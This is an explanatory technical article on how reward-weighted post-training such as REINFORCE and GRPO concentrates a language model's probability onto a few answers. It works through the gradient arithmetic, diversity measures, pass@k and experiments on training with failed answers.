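# How reward-weighted training concentrates probability in language models and reduces the diversity of their outputs

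## What do reward-weighted updates change, and how is output diversity measured?

Developers pretrain a large language model on a very large body of text, then post-train it to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. In one family of post-training methods, the model produces several answers to a prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more likely and, in most versions, the low-scoring ones less likely. When a program does the scoring, for instance by comparing a final answer with a known solution or by running tests on generated code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is usually 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails.

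Reward-weighted training raises accuracy, but it often narrows the range of outputs a model produces. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, on graph-colouring puzzles and tracked its answers to a puzzle with six valid colourings. The model became more accurate, and one colouring came to dominate its correct answers, although the reward did not favour it over the other five. Most of the 2026 work on this narrowing consists of preprints that report training experiments on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

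### The policy and the update

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position the network computes a number z_v, called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(v | context) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The context is the prompt together with the tokens written so far. Since the probabilities sum to 1, raising one token's probability must lower that of at least one other token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, a formulation that *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses in its analysis of diversity. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of only about 0.13. For a given prompt x, the model thus defines a probability distribution over an enormous number of possible answers y. In reinforcement learning,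 this distribution is called the policy, and an answer sampled from it during training is called a rollout.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, organises the subject around one form of update. Applied to whole answers, it reads

change in parameters ∝ Σ w(y) ∇ log π(y | x), summed over the rollouts.

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space in which the log-probability of y rises fastest. The weight w(y) is a number computed from the reward. A positive weight moves the parameters to make y more likely, a negative weight moves them to make y less likely, and the weight's magnitude scales the update.

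The form of the reward-weighted update comes from the gradient of the expected reward, Σ π(y | x) R(y). This gradient is Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x). Because ∇π = π ∇ log π, it equals the average of R(y) ∇ log π(y | x) over answers sampled from the policy. A trainer can therefore estimate the gradient from a handful of rollouts, and the scoring program only has to supply one number for each.

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is an algorithm that does nearly this calculation. Its weight is R − b, where the baseline b is a typical reward, such as the batch average. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, since ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples, but it makes the estimate much less noisy. R − b is the simplest form of the advantage, and its sign determines whether the update reinforces or suppresses a rollout.

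Fine-tuning on filtered samples is also a way of weighting them, although it looks closer to ordinary supervised training. The trainer samples answers, discards those that fail the check and trains on the rest. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) traces this line of work through RFT, ReST and ReST-EM, and *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies RAFT, a related method that also keeps only positively rewarded answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes filtering as giving every kept sample a weight of one. The paper presents REINFORCE as an improvement that uses all the samples and gives the poor ones less weight, or negative weight.

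*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), had already put these methods and several others into one formula, with a "gradient coefficient" in place of w. When rewards are 1 or 0, the main choices are as follows.

| Method | Source of the answers | Weight if correct | Weight if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Curated examples | 1 | (none in the data) |
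| Filtered fine-tuning | Model before this training | 1 | 0 |
| Online filtered fine-tuning | Current policy | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE with baseline b | Current policy | 1 − b | −b |
| GRPO | Current policy | (1 − group mean) / group s.d. | −(group mean) / group s.d. |

With b = 0, REINFORCE on right-or-wrong rewards uses the same weights as online filtered fine-tuning. The methods in the table differ in whether failures carry a negative weight, how the weights scale with prompt difficulty, and whether the answers come from the current policy or an earlier, frozen one.

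### GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards

GRPO takes its baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. For each prompt, the trainer samples a group of answers (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the main experiments of d'Aliberti and colleagues), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that answer. A clipping rule sets a token's gradient to zero once repeated updates on the same batch have moved its probability far enough in the intended direction, so it has no effect when there is only one update per batch. An optional KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model at the start of training.

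Suppose that a fraction m of the group is correct. The mean reward is m. The variance is m(1 − m)² + (1 − m)m², which simplifies to m(1 − m). Dividing each centred reward by the square root of this gives the two advantages:

correct rollout: (1 − m) / √(m(1 − m)) = √((1 − m)/m)

incorrect rollout: −m / √(m(1 − m)) = −√(m/(1 − m))

When 2 of 8 answers are correct, m is 0.25, and the advantage is about 1.73 for each correct answer and about −0.58 for each incorrect one. At m = 0.5 the advantages are 1 and −1, and at m = 0.9 they are about 0.33 and −3. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the same expressions and concludes that GRPO mostly reinforces the rare successes on prompts that the policy usually fails, and mostly penalises the rare failures on prompts that it usually solves.

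The total positive weight always equals the total negative weight in size. In the example, the correct answers contribute 2 × 1.73 and the incorrect ones 6 × 0.58, both about 3.46. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that, in general, each total is √(m(1 − m)) per rollout, which is largest at m = 0.5 and zero when m is 0 or 1. If a group is all correct or all incorrect, every centred reward is zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of that update (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero). The formulas are also slightly idealised for small groups. *SPPO* (2026) notes that the sample standard deviation is larger by a factor of √(N/(N − 1)) for a group of N, which shrinks both advantages by about 6 per cent in a group of 8.

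Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. Ignoring sampling noise, clipping and the KL penalty, the expected GRPO update for a prompt with success rate m is the gradient of m multiplied by 1/√(m(1 − m)), which is 2 at m = 0.5 and about 10 at m = 0.01. This factor is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cannot favour one correct answer over another.

### Correct mass and the within-correct distribution

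The two advantages depend only on m. So a correct rollout that repeats the model's most common solution receives the same weight as a correct rollout in the same group whose solution the model has hardly ever produced. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) splits the policy into two parts, which helps show what this equal weighting leaves undetermined.

The first part is the correct mass, the total probability that the policy gives to all correct answers to a prompt x. The fraction of correct rollouts in a group is an estimate of this total, so m can stand for both. The second part is the within-correct distribution q, which describes how the correct mass is divided among the correct answers. For a correct answer y, q(y) = π(y | x)/m, so the probability of y is m × q(y).

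With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward for a prompt is exactly m and does not depend on q. For example, if a problem has four correct answers, a policy that always gives the first and a policy that gives each a quarter of the time both have m = 1 and an expected reward of 1. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. They call the mass on satisfactory answers "quality" and an even spread among those answers "diversity", and prove that a policy gradient with a 0/1 reward optimises only quality. Training can still change q, because an update can shift a quantity on which its objective does not depend, and the graph-colouring example suggests that it does.

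Both groups also treat an even spread as the ideal, which is more debatable. D'Aliberti and colleagues are more careful on this point, noting that an alternative solution may pass the check and still be risky or costly to carry out. One can measure the distribution over correct answers without assuming it should be even.

Measuring diversity requires deciding what counts as a single answer. If every distinct text counts, a change of wording makes a new solution, and almost any model looks diverse. Researchers therefore group texts and add up the probabilities in each group. In ModeBench, the benchmark that d'Aliberti and colleagues built, the program that checks an answer also returns an identity for the solution. In the graph domain this identity is the colouring itself; in Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it is a normalised form of the computation that led to the answer. *EliteReplay* (2026)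 assigns each solution a strategy, a deterministic description of how the solution is constructed that ignores surface detail. Solutions in free-form mathematics are harder to group. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in technique, problem setup or viewpoint, as when one proof uses coordinates and another uses synthetic geometry. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares a model's valid strategies with a human reference set to measure what share of the known strategies the model recovers. The number of solutions depends on how they are grouped, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable.

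### What the diversity measures record

Token entropy requires the least extra computation of the diversity measures, because training already computes the necessary probabilities. At one position it is −Σ π(v | context) log π(v | context), which is zero when a single token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Averaging over the positions of sampled answers gives one number for the policy.

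Token entropy can rank a policy with fewer solution methods as more diverse. One model might solve every quadratic equation by factoring but, at 20 points in a 200-token answer, choose between two equally likely synonyms. Its token entropy is 0.1 bits per token, and it can produce about a million different texts, all using the same method. A second model, also writing 200-token answers, might choose at the first token between factoring and completing the square, with equal probability, and then always use the same wording for each method. Its token entropy is 0.005 bits per token, a twentieth of the first model's, but it uses twice as many methods. Li and colleagues object to token entropy because it measures uncertainty about the next token rather than variation in meaning, and because summing it over an answer favours long answers. Lochab and colleagues also note that a policy can stay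 uncertain token by token while its solutions collapse to a few.

A second measure is the entropy of the final results, which the evaluator extracts from many sampled answers, ignoring their wording. On a problem with one correct result, this entropy tends to zero as the probability of that result approaches 1, even if the model reaches it by ten different methods. It therefore measures only how much the results agree. On a problem with several correct results, it is more informative, but it still counts incorrect results as variety. Four correct results with a probability of 1/4 each have an entropy of 2 bits, and so do two correct and two incorrect results with the same probabilities. Pan and colleagues make this objection to entropy in general, because it measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, regardless of whether the outputs are any good.

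The remedy is to exclude wrong answers and use q_c, the share of correct answers that use solution c. The chance that two randomly chosen correct answers use different solutions is 1 − Σ q_c², which d'Aliberti and colleagues call pairwise correct-mode diversity. It is 0 when every correct answer uses the same solution and 1 − 1/n when n solutions have equal shares. The effective number of distinct solutions is the number of equally common solutions that would give the observed diversity. It can be calculated as 1/Σ q_c² or as the exponential of the entropy of the shares. For four solutions with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first formula gives 1.06 and the second 1.18. These measures describe what a user would typically see, and they change little when a rare solution disappears. They are also undefined when the model gets nothing right and unreliable when it gets little right,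 so d'Aliberti and colleagues require a minimum number of correct answers before they compute theirs.

Counting the distinct correct solutions in k samples does register rare ones. The expected count, which *EliteReplay* calls U@k and d'Aliberti and colleagues call distinct@K, is Σ [1 − (1 − m q_c)^k]. Because it depends on the product m q_c, it can rise with accuracy even as the shares become more unequal. Suppose that before training a model has a correct mass of 0.2, divided equally among four solutions, and that afterwards it has a correct mass of 1, with shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The expected count in eight samples rises from 1.35 to 2.01, while the effective number, in its first version, falls from 4 to 1.37. A user who draws eight answers gets more distinct correct solutions on average than before, even though the model has moved most of its correct mass to one solution.

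When no program can identify solutions, researchers often compare the texts of the answers. Lexical measures count different words and phrases or the overlap between answers. Embedding measures use a second network to turn each answer into a vector, then average the similarity between pairs of vectors. Li and colleagues base their training signal on such similarities. These measures don't need an agreed list of strategies, but they can overstate or understate how much strategies differ. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* observes that two solutions can look different but follow the same strategy, or look mostly alike but rest on different mathematics. Nonsense also counts as diversity unless the evaluator compares only correct answers. The "effective diversity" measure in *EliteReplay* avoids this by counting dissimilarity only in pairs where both samples are correct.

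A language model can also judge diversity. *LAD* (2026) uses GPT-4 to rate the diversity of 16 attempts at a competition problem from 1, where at least 14 use essentially the same approach, to 5, where there are four or more distinctly different strategies. A judge can detect changes of method that word counts miss. But the ratings in *LAD* are for attempted approaches, whether or not they succeed, and the scale's categories overlap, so three distinct approaches could earn a 3 or a 4. Judging also requires an extra model call, and the quality of the ratings depends on the judge.

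### What pass@k can and cannot show

The most widely reported measure in this literature is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over problems. If each sampled answer to a problem is correct with probability m, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − m)^k, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, the measure shows which problems the model can solve at all, given enough attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer.

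Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. For example, on a benchmark of two problems, the base model might solve the first with probability 0.30 per attempt and the second with probability 0.02. Training then raises the first probability to 0.90 and lowers the second to 0.001.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
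| 6 | 0.498 | 0.503 |
| 7 | 0.525 | 0.503 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.55 |

The curves cross between six and seven attempts. By a hundred attempts, both models are almost certain to solve the first problem, so the difference comes from the second, which the base model solves at least once with probability 0.87 and the trained model with probability 0.10. This happens because pass@k has diminishing returns in m. Raising m from 0.30 to 0.90 on one problem adds 0.60 to its pass@1 but almost nothing to its pass@100, so at k = 100 a small loss on a hard problem can outweigh the gain. Several groups have reported such reversals. Earlier, *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved majority voting among samples but not pass@k.

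Pass@k measures coverage of problems and cannot show how many methods solve any one of them, because the formula for a single problem contains m but not q. If the trained model solves the first problem with probability 0.90, its pass@k is 1 − 0.1^k whether one method has all of that probability or nine methods have 0.10 each. The crossing in the table shows that the probability of a correct answer fell on one of the problems, which is not direct evidence that the trained model has fewer ways to solve a problem. A model could also lose eight of its nine methods while its pass@k rises at every k, as long as the ninth gains more probability than the others lose.

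A model can have nearly perfect pass@k with almost no variety in its answers. D'Aliberti and colleagues drew eight answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, for each of 128 graph-colouring puzzles. All 1,024 answers were valid, so pass@8 was 1. The eight answers to a puzzle contained on average 1.16 distinct colourings, and 95.1 per cent of pairs of correct answers had the same colouring. The researchers tested a finished product and had no earlier checkpoint for comparison, so we cannot tell whether reinforcement learning or some other stage of training reduced the variety.

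## How does one update move probability between tokens?

A rollout is a sequence of sampled tokens, and a reward-weighted update applies the rollout's advantage to each of them. At a given position, the policy sampled one token, s, from a distribution p over the vocabulary. The update raises or lowers log p_s, and it also changes the probability of every other token. The changes to the other tokens determine whether the distribution becomes narrower or wider, and for a single position they can be calculated by hand.

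### The gradient at one position

The softmax gives the sampled token a log-probability of

log p_s = z_s − log Σ_u exp(z_u)

Differentiating this with respect to a logit z_v produces two terms. The first is 1 if v is the sampled token and 0 otherwise. The second is −exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u), which is −p_v. The gradient is therefore a one-hot vector, with 1 at the sampled token and 0 everywhere else, minus the current distribution. With advantage A and step size η, one step changes the logits by

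sampled token: Δz_s = ηA(1 − p_s)

any other token: Δz_v = −ηA p_v

A positive advantage raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others, with the largest drops for the most likely tokens. A negative advantage does the reverse. The sampled token's logit changes in proportion to 1 − p_s, where p_s is that token's probability, so an unlikely token's logit moves further when it is sampled than a likely token's does.

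The new probability of each token v is p_v exp(Δz_v), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This calculation treats the logits as directly adjustable, but training changes them through the network's parameters. Those parameters produce the logits at all positions, so a step at one position also changes the logits at others.

### Three tokens

Suppose the policy gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three tokens, the step size is 1, and the advantage is 1 or −1.

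| Update | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Reward the first | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.05 |
| Reward the second | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 1.28 |
| Reward the third | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 1.56 |
| Penalise the first | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.41 |
| Penalise the second | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Penalise the third | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

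In the last row, a penalty on the third token changes the three logits by 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9. The second token's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.26 even though its logit rises, because the first token's logit rises twice as much and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

For a small step, the change in p_v is p_v(Δz_v − Σ_u p_u Δz_u), so a token gains only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average. Putting in the logit changes for a penalty gives a condition for an unsampled token v to gain:

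p_v + p_s > Σ_u p_u²

In the example, the right-hand side, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, is 0.46. When the policy draws the third token and is penalized for it, the left-hand side is 0.7 for the first token and 0.4 for the second, so the first gains probability and the second loses it. The sum of squares never exceeds the largest probability, so a penalty on the top token raises every other token. A penalty on any lower token always raises the top one and sometimes lowers the others.

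Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, call this the squeeze effect, a name from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. Their lemma is that penalising any token other than the top one raises the top token's logit more than any other logit. They also connect the distribution at one position to the variety of whole answers, by calculating the expected number of different tokens that K rollouts choose there. In the example, eight rollouts that reach the position choose 2.5 different tokens on average before the update, and 2.1 after a penalty on the third token. As the top token's probability approaches 1, the expected number approaches 1 for any fixed K.

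The effect of an update on diversity thus depends on the sign of the advantage and the rank of the sampled token. Rewarding the top token or penalising an unlikely one narrows the distribution. Rewarding an unlikely token or penalising the top one widens it. Updates on middle-ranked tokens can narrow or widen it. In the example, rewarding the second token swaps the order of the first two and barely changes the entropy.

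The rule also holds in real training, where positions share parameters. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) scaled the advantages of the 20 per cent most probable or least probable tokens in correct or incorrect rollouts up or down. In correct rollouts, entropy fell faster when likely tokens got extra weight and rose when unlikely tokens did. The pattern reversed for incorrect rollouts, as expected from the arithmetic.

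### Confident and undecided positions

How far a single update moves the sampled token depends heavily on how sure the policy already is. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, compare two cases. In the first, one token has probability 1 − ε, and the policy draws it. In the second, N tokens share almost all the probability equally, and the policy draws one of those. To first order, the sampled token's probability changes by

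one dominant token: ηAε²

N equal tokens: ηA(1/N)(1 − 1/N)

The first expression is 0.0001ηA at ε = 0.01, and the second is 0.25ηA at N = 2, which is 2,500 times as large. The formula holds for both signs of A, so a penalty on a token with probability 0.99 barely lowers that probability. Penalties are therefore very slow to correct a position that has collapsed onto a wrong token.

RRV and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the case of N tokens. The change in a token's probability shrinks as N grows, so they argue that a policy with many plausible alternatives should not concentrate on one of them within a few steps. They also prove that a penalty on one of the N tokens moves the freed probability mostly to the other N − 1, which they interpret as a shift towards other ways of solving the problem. Both results describe a single step, so they don't rule out one token becoming dominant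 after thousands of steps. The first result is also weaker than it looks. Although the absolute change falls from 0.25ηA at N = 2 to about 0.19ηA at N = 4, the change as a share of the token's own probability rises from 0.5ηA to 0.75ηA.

Their experiment is consistent with the theory but does not test it in isolation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on up to 64 different correct solutions per question, all written by the model itself, and then applied GRPO. On six mathematics benchmarks, pass@64 was 2.26 to 6.55 per cent higher than after GRPO alone. The fine-tuning also gave the model many more correct solutions to learn from, which might have helped regardless of what happened at the branching points.

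### Narrowing under a constant reward

Since ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples, a reward that is the same for every output should not change the policy on average. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) found that training with such a reward still changed the model.

Choshen and colleagues trained a German–English translation model with REINFORCE, using a reward based on BLEU, which scores the overlap between a translation and a human reference. BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73, and the average entropy of the next-token distributions fell from 3.45 to 2.82. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, BLEU still rose to 30.72. They called the increase in the probability of the most likely tokens the peakiness effect, and suspected that it accounted for part of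 the improvement that others had credited to the reward.

A simulation isolated the effect using a single softmax over 30,715 tokens, with starting logits from a real translation model. Across 10,000 starting distributions, one step with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. In a second setting, the reward was 2 for one target token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most likely at the start and 0 for the rest. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps, but the target token became the most likely token in that time only when it had started as the second most likely.

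The three-token example shows how a distribution can narrow even when the average change in each logit is zero. If every draw earns a reward of 1, the policy lands in the "reward the first" row with probability 0.6, "reward the second" with probability 0.3 and "reward the third" with probability 0.1. Across these outcomes, entropy averages 1.17 bits, down from 1.30, and the probability of the most likely token averages 0.66. The logit changes would cancel over many draws from the same distribution, but the distribution changes after each draw.

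Because of this cancellation, probability concentrates only through sampling noise or a difference in success between tokens. This qualifies Peng and colleagues' argument that positive updates concentrate probability because the policy samples the top token most often and so reinforces it most often. Rewarding any other token lowers the top token's logit, and when all tokens earn the same reward, these decreases cancel the increases on average. If the first two tokens in the example always led to a correct answer and the third never did, the average logit changes under a 0/1 reward would be 0.06, 0.03 and −0.09. The likelier of the two good tokens gains more, and whole solutions compete in a similar way.

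Later results in translation weakened the suspicion about quality. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested two situations that the earlier experiment had not distinguished. When the model trained further on the kind of text it already knew, the best method raised BLEU only from 34.12 to 34.68, and a constant reward left it at 34.13. With so little to gain, an uninformative reward can look nearly as good as an informative one. When the model had to adapt to a new kind of text, a real reward raised BLEU from 20.35 to 22.62. The score reached 24.53 when the trainer also subtracted the average reward, so that poor translations received a negative weight. A constant reward gave no improvement, although it raised the average probability of the top token by 115 per cent, more than any run with a real reward.

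Peakiness therefore does not explain the gains in quality, but training does narrow the distribution. In every policy-gradient run that Kiegeland and Kreutzer report, the top token became likelier, whether or not the reward was informative. They also slowed the narrowing by sampling at a higher temperature during training, which flattens the distribution from which the policy draws.

### Does training on failures preserve diversity?

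A penalty can widen or narrow a distribution, so the net effect of negative samples has to be measured experimentally. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct rollouts and another only on its incorrect ones. They sampled eight rollouts for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and gave each rollout a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was not. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 on three test sets, in per cent.

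| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Incorrect rollouts only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |

A model trained without rewards for correct answers came within a point of GRPO at pass@1 on all three sets and lost nothing at pass@256. Its entropy on held-out problems stayed near that of the base model. Entropy dropped quickly when training used only correct rollouts, and entropy under GRPO was between the two.

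Zhu and colleagues explain this with the same gradient as above. A penalty raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the freed probability goes mostly to alternatives that were already likely. It barely lowers the probability of a token that the model is nearly certain about, which protects ordinary grammar in wrong answers. Penalties stop once the model stops making mistakes, whereas rewards for correct answers keep raising the probability of a solution that the model has already learned.

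Some of the differences in the table are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3 and 46.7 per cent is two problems. The GRPO run also had a KL penalty, which the correct-only and incorrect-only runs did not, so the sign of the reward may not explain all of the difference between GRPO and those runs. The correct-only and incorrect-only runs are easier to compare with each other, and they differ by nearly six points on MATH at pass@256. Performance declined noticeably after several hundred gradient steps of incorrect-only training. Including positive rewards at a tenth of their weight avoided the decline and reached 76.6 and 96.7 per cent on MATH.

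Peng and colleagues agree with Zhu and colleagues about the gradient but not about its effect. Zhu and colleagues' account fits a penalty on the top-ranked token, which raises the probability of every alternative. But the same penalty on a lower-ranked token raises the probability of the top token. Peng and colleagues tracked the average log-probability of the first, second and third-ranked tokens through training. Under GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the top token's average rose almost to 0, while the second-ranked token's fell below −8, equivalent to a probability of about 0.0003. Probability concentrated faster when they trained only on correct responses. Training only on incorrect responses slowed the concentration, but the gap between the top token and the others still widened.

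The same thing happens in the three-token example if every draw leads to a wrong answer and is penalised. In 60 per cent of cases the penalised token is the top one, and entropy rises to 1.41 bits. In the rest it is a lower token, and entropy drops to 1.00 or 0.89 bits. The average is 1.21 bits, a little above the 1.17 for rewards but still below the starting value. The training curves are consistent with this account but do not prove it, because a model that becomes more accurate for any reason is likely to become more certain too.

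The slow concentration also did not reduce the share of problems the model could solve given many attempts. When Peng and colleagues ran incorrect-only training themselves on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@256 over six mathematics benchmarks was 80.3 per cent, compared with 76.4 for the base model and 76.1 after GRPO. The advantage was much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where incorrect-only training reached 69.7 per cent, compared with 68.9 for the base model and 69.5 after GRPO.

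Tang and colleagues tested how the results depend on the starting model, using three different base models and comparing against DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, incorrect-only training only matched DAPO at pass@32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model's answers, got worse under both correct-only and incorrect-only training, and kept getting worse as training continued. On Qwen3-8B-Base, correct-only training led the model to guess answers without working them out, while under incorrect-only training it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters.

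Many penalties on top tokens would be expected to cause this garbling, because each one raises the probability of all the alternatives, including irrelevant ones, and no reward singles out the good ones. Negative-only training seems to depend on the model's second and third choices being sensible. Peng and colleagues' results on logic puzzles also suggest this. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved only 3.1 per cent of problems at the first attempt. GRPO raised this to 34.0 per cent, while the recipe with positive rewards at a tenth of their weight lowered it to 0.8 per cent. Tang and colleagues varied the balance on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got their best validation results with a much milder imbalance, in which positive advantages had half the weight of negative ones.

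### Preserving the top candidates

If the effect of an update depends on the rank of the sampled token, a trainer can use rank when computing the update. Peng and colleagues do this in a method called candidate-aware support preservation (CaSP). CaSP changes GRPO in two ways, but only at the most uncertain positions in each response, which by default are the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

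The first change applies to correct rollouts, where CaSP replaces the one-hot vector with a target that gives the sampled token 1 − α and divides the remaining α equally among the N most likely tokens, including the sampled one if it is among them. The gradient is this target minus p. In the main mathematics runs, α is 0.01 and N is 3. An ordinary reward for the top token pushes its probability towards 1 however high it already is. With the smoothed target, this push stops at about 0.993, where the other two candidates have 0.0033 each. When all draws earn the same reward, the ordinary terms cancel on average, as before, leaving a weak pull of strength α towards an even split among the top N.

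The second change applies to incorrect rollouts. If the sampled token was the policy's top choice, CaSP multiplies its negative weight by 1.1, which strengthens the penalties that widen the distribution. It doesn't change the penalties on lower-ranked tokens, which narrow the distribution.

In a small simulation, the policy makes three choices in a row from four options, A to D, and six of the 64 possible sequences earn a reward. GRPO ended with nearly all its probability on one of the six. Adding an entropy bonus kept probability on all six but also spread it over sequences that earn no reward, and accuracy was 0.48. CaSP kept all six, as intended, with an accuracy of 1.00. The simulation stores a separate distribution for every state, so it lacks the interference between positions that occurs in a real network.

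Language models show smaller gains in the same direction. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, first for pass@1 and then for pass@k at the largest k tested in that comparison.

| Model | Base model | GRPO | CaSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (k = 256) | 25.8 / 76.4 | 41.7 / 76.1 | 43.4 / 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (k = 128) | 29.4 / 75.9 | 46.5 / 71.6 | 49.0 / 76.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (k = 256) | 14.2 / 68.9 | 23.3 / 69.5 | 24.0 / 70.8 |

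The row for the 32-billion-parameter model uses α = 0.05. The pattern also holds for logic. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, pass@128 was 94.2 per cent for the base model, 86.8 after GRPO and 92.1 after CaSP, so CaSP recovered most of the loss. Scores on single benchmarks are noisy. Two of the paper's tables report pass@256 for CaSP on AIME 2024 at the same sampling temperature, and one gives 78.0 while the other gives 84.0. Outside the simulation, the evidence is pass@k and token probabilities. Peng and colleagues did not count how many different solutions the trained models find for a problem.

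The extra penalty seems to help more than the smoothing, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 79.9 per cent at pass@256 with the penalty alone and 78.9 per cent with the smoothing alone. The floor of 0.0033 cannot by itself explain the gain, because the evaluation sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability, and a candidate at the floor would never be sampled. CaSP must therefore keep some positions well short of collapse. The choice of tokens also matters, since pass@1 fell from 43.4 to 34.1 per cent when Peng and colleagues applied CaSP to every token instead of the uncertain fifth. Because CaSP uses the model's own ranking, it cannot directly restore a useful token that has already dropped out of the top N.

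## Why does one of several equally correct solutions take over?

CaSP is designed to keep several tokens available at one position, but a policy can also lose whole solutions. With right-or-wrong rewards, the objective does nothing to prevent this, because it depends only on the total probability of correct answers. Lochab and colleagues prove that every policy that puts all its probability on correct answers maximises the expected reward, however it divides that probability among them.

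The objective therefore cannot explain why training so often ends near a policy that always gives the same answer. The explanation has to come from how the policy changes during training. The simplest model of these changes treats each whole answer as a single choice with its own logit.

### How a small lead grows

In this model, the gradient from the previous section carries over with answers in place of tokens. Averaged over the policy's samples, a small step of plain policy gradient changes the logits in proportion to

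correct answer i: p_i(1 − m)

incorrect answer j: −p_j m

Here 1 − m and −m are the advantages when the baseline is the expected reward, and the factor p_i or p_j reflects how often the policy samples the answer. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. For two correct answers, log(p₁/p₂) therefore grows at the rate

plain policy gradient: (1 − m)(p₁ − p₂)

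GRPO: √((1 − m)/m) (p₁ − p₂)

We divide the first line by √(m(1 − m)), the standard deviation of the rewards, to get the second. Both rates are positive whenever the first answer is the more likely one. Each correct rollout earns the same advantage, but the policy samples the more likely answer more often and so reinforces it more in total.

Both rates also shrink as the policy becomes more accurate, because a correct answer has an advantage only while the policy still makes mistakes. At m = 0.9, the factor multiplying p₁ − p₂ is 0.10 for plain policy gradient and 0.33 for GRPO. At m = 0.99, the factors are 0.01 and 0.10. GRPO's rescaling therefore makes the drift last longer after most answers are correct.

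For example, suppose a policy starts with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 on two correct answers and 0.7 on one wrong answer. Solving the equations gives the following path, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Correct mass m | The two correct answers | Share of the likelier one | Time, plain | Time, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.200 / 0.100 | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.355 / 0.145 | 71% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
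| 0.90 | 0.751 / 0.149 | 83% | 10 | 4.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.925 / 0.065 | 93% | 62 | 12 |
| 0.999 | 0.976 / 0.023 | 98% | 530 | 35 |

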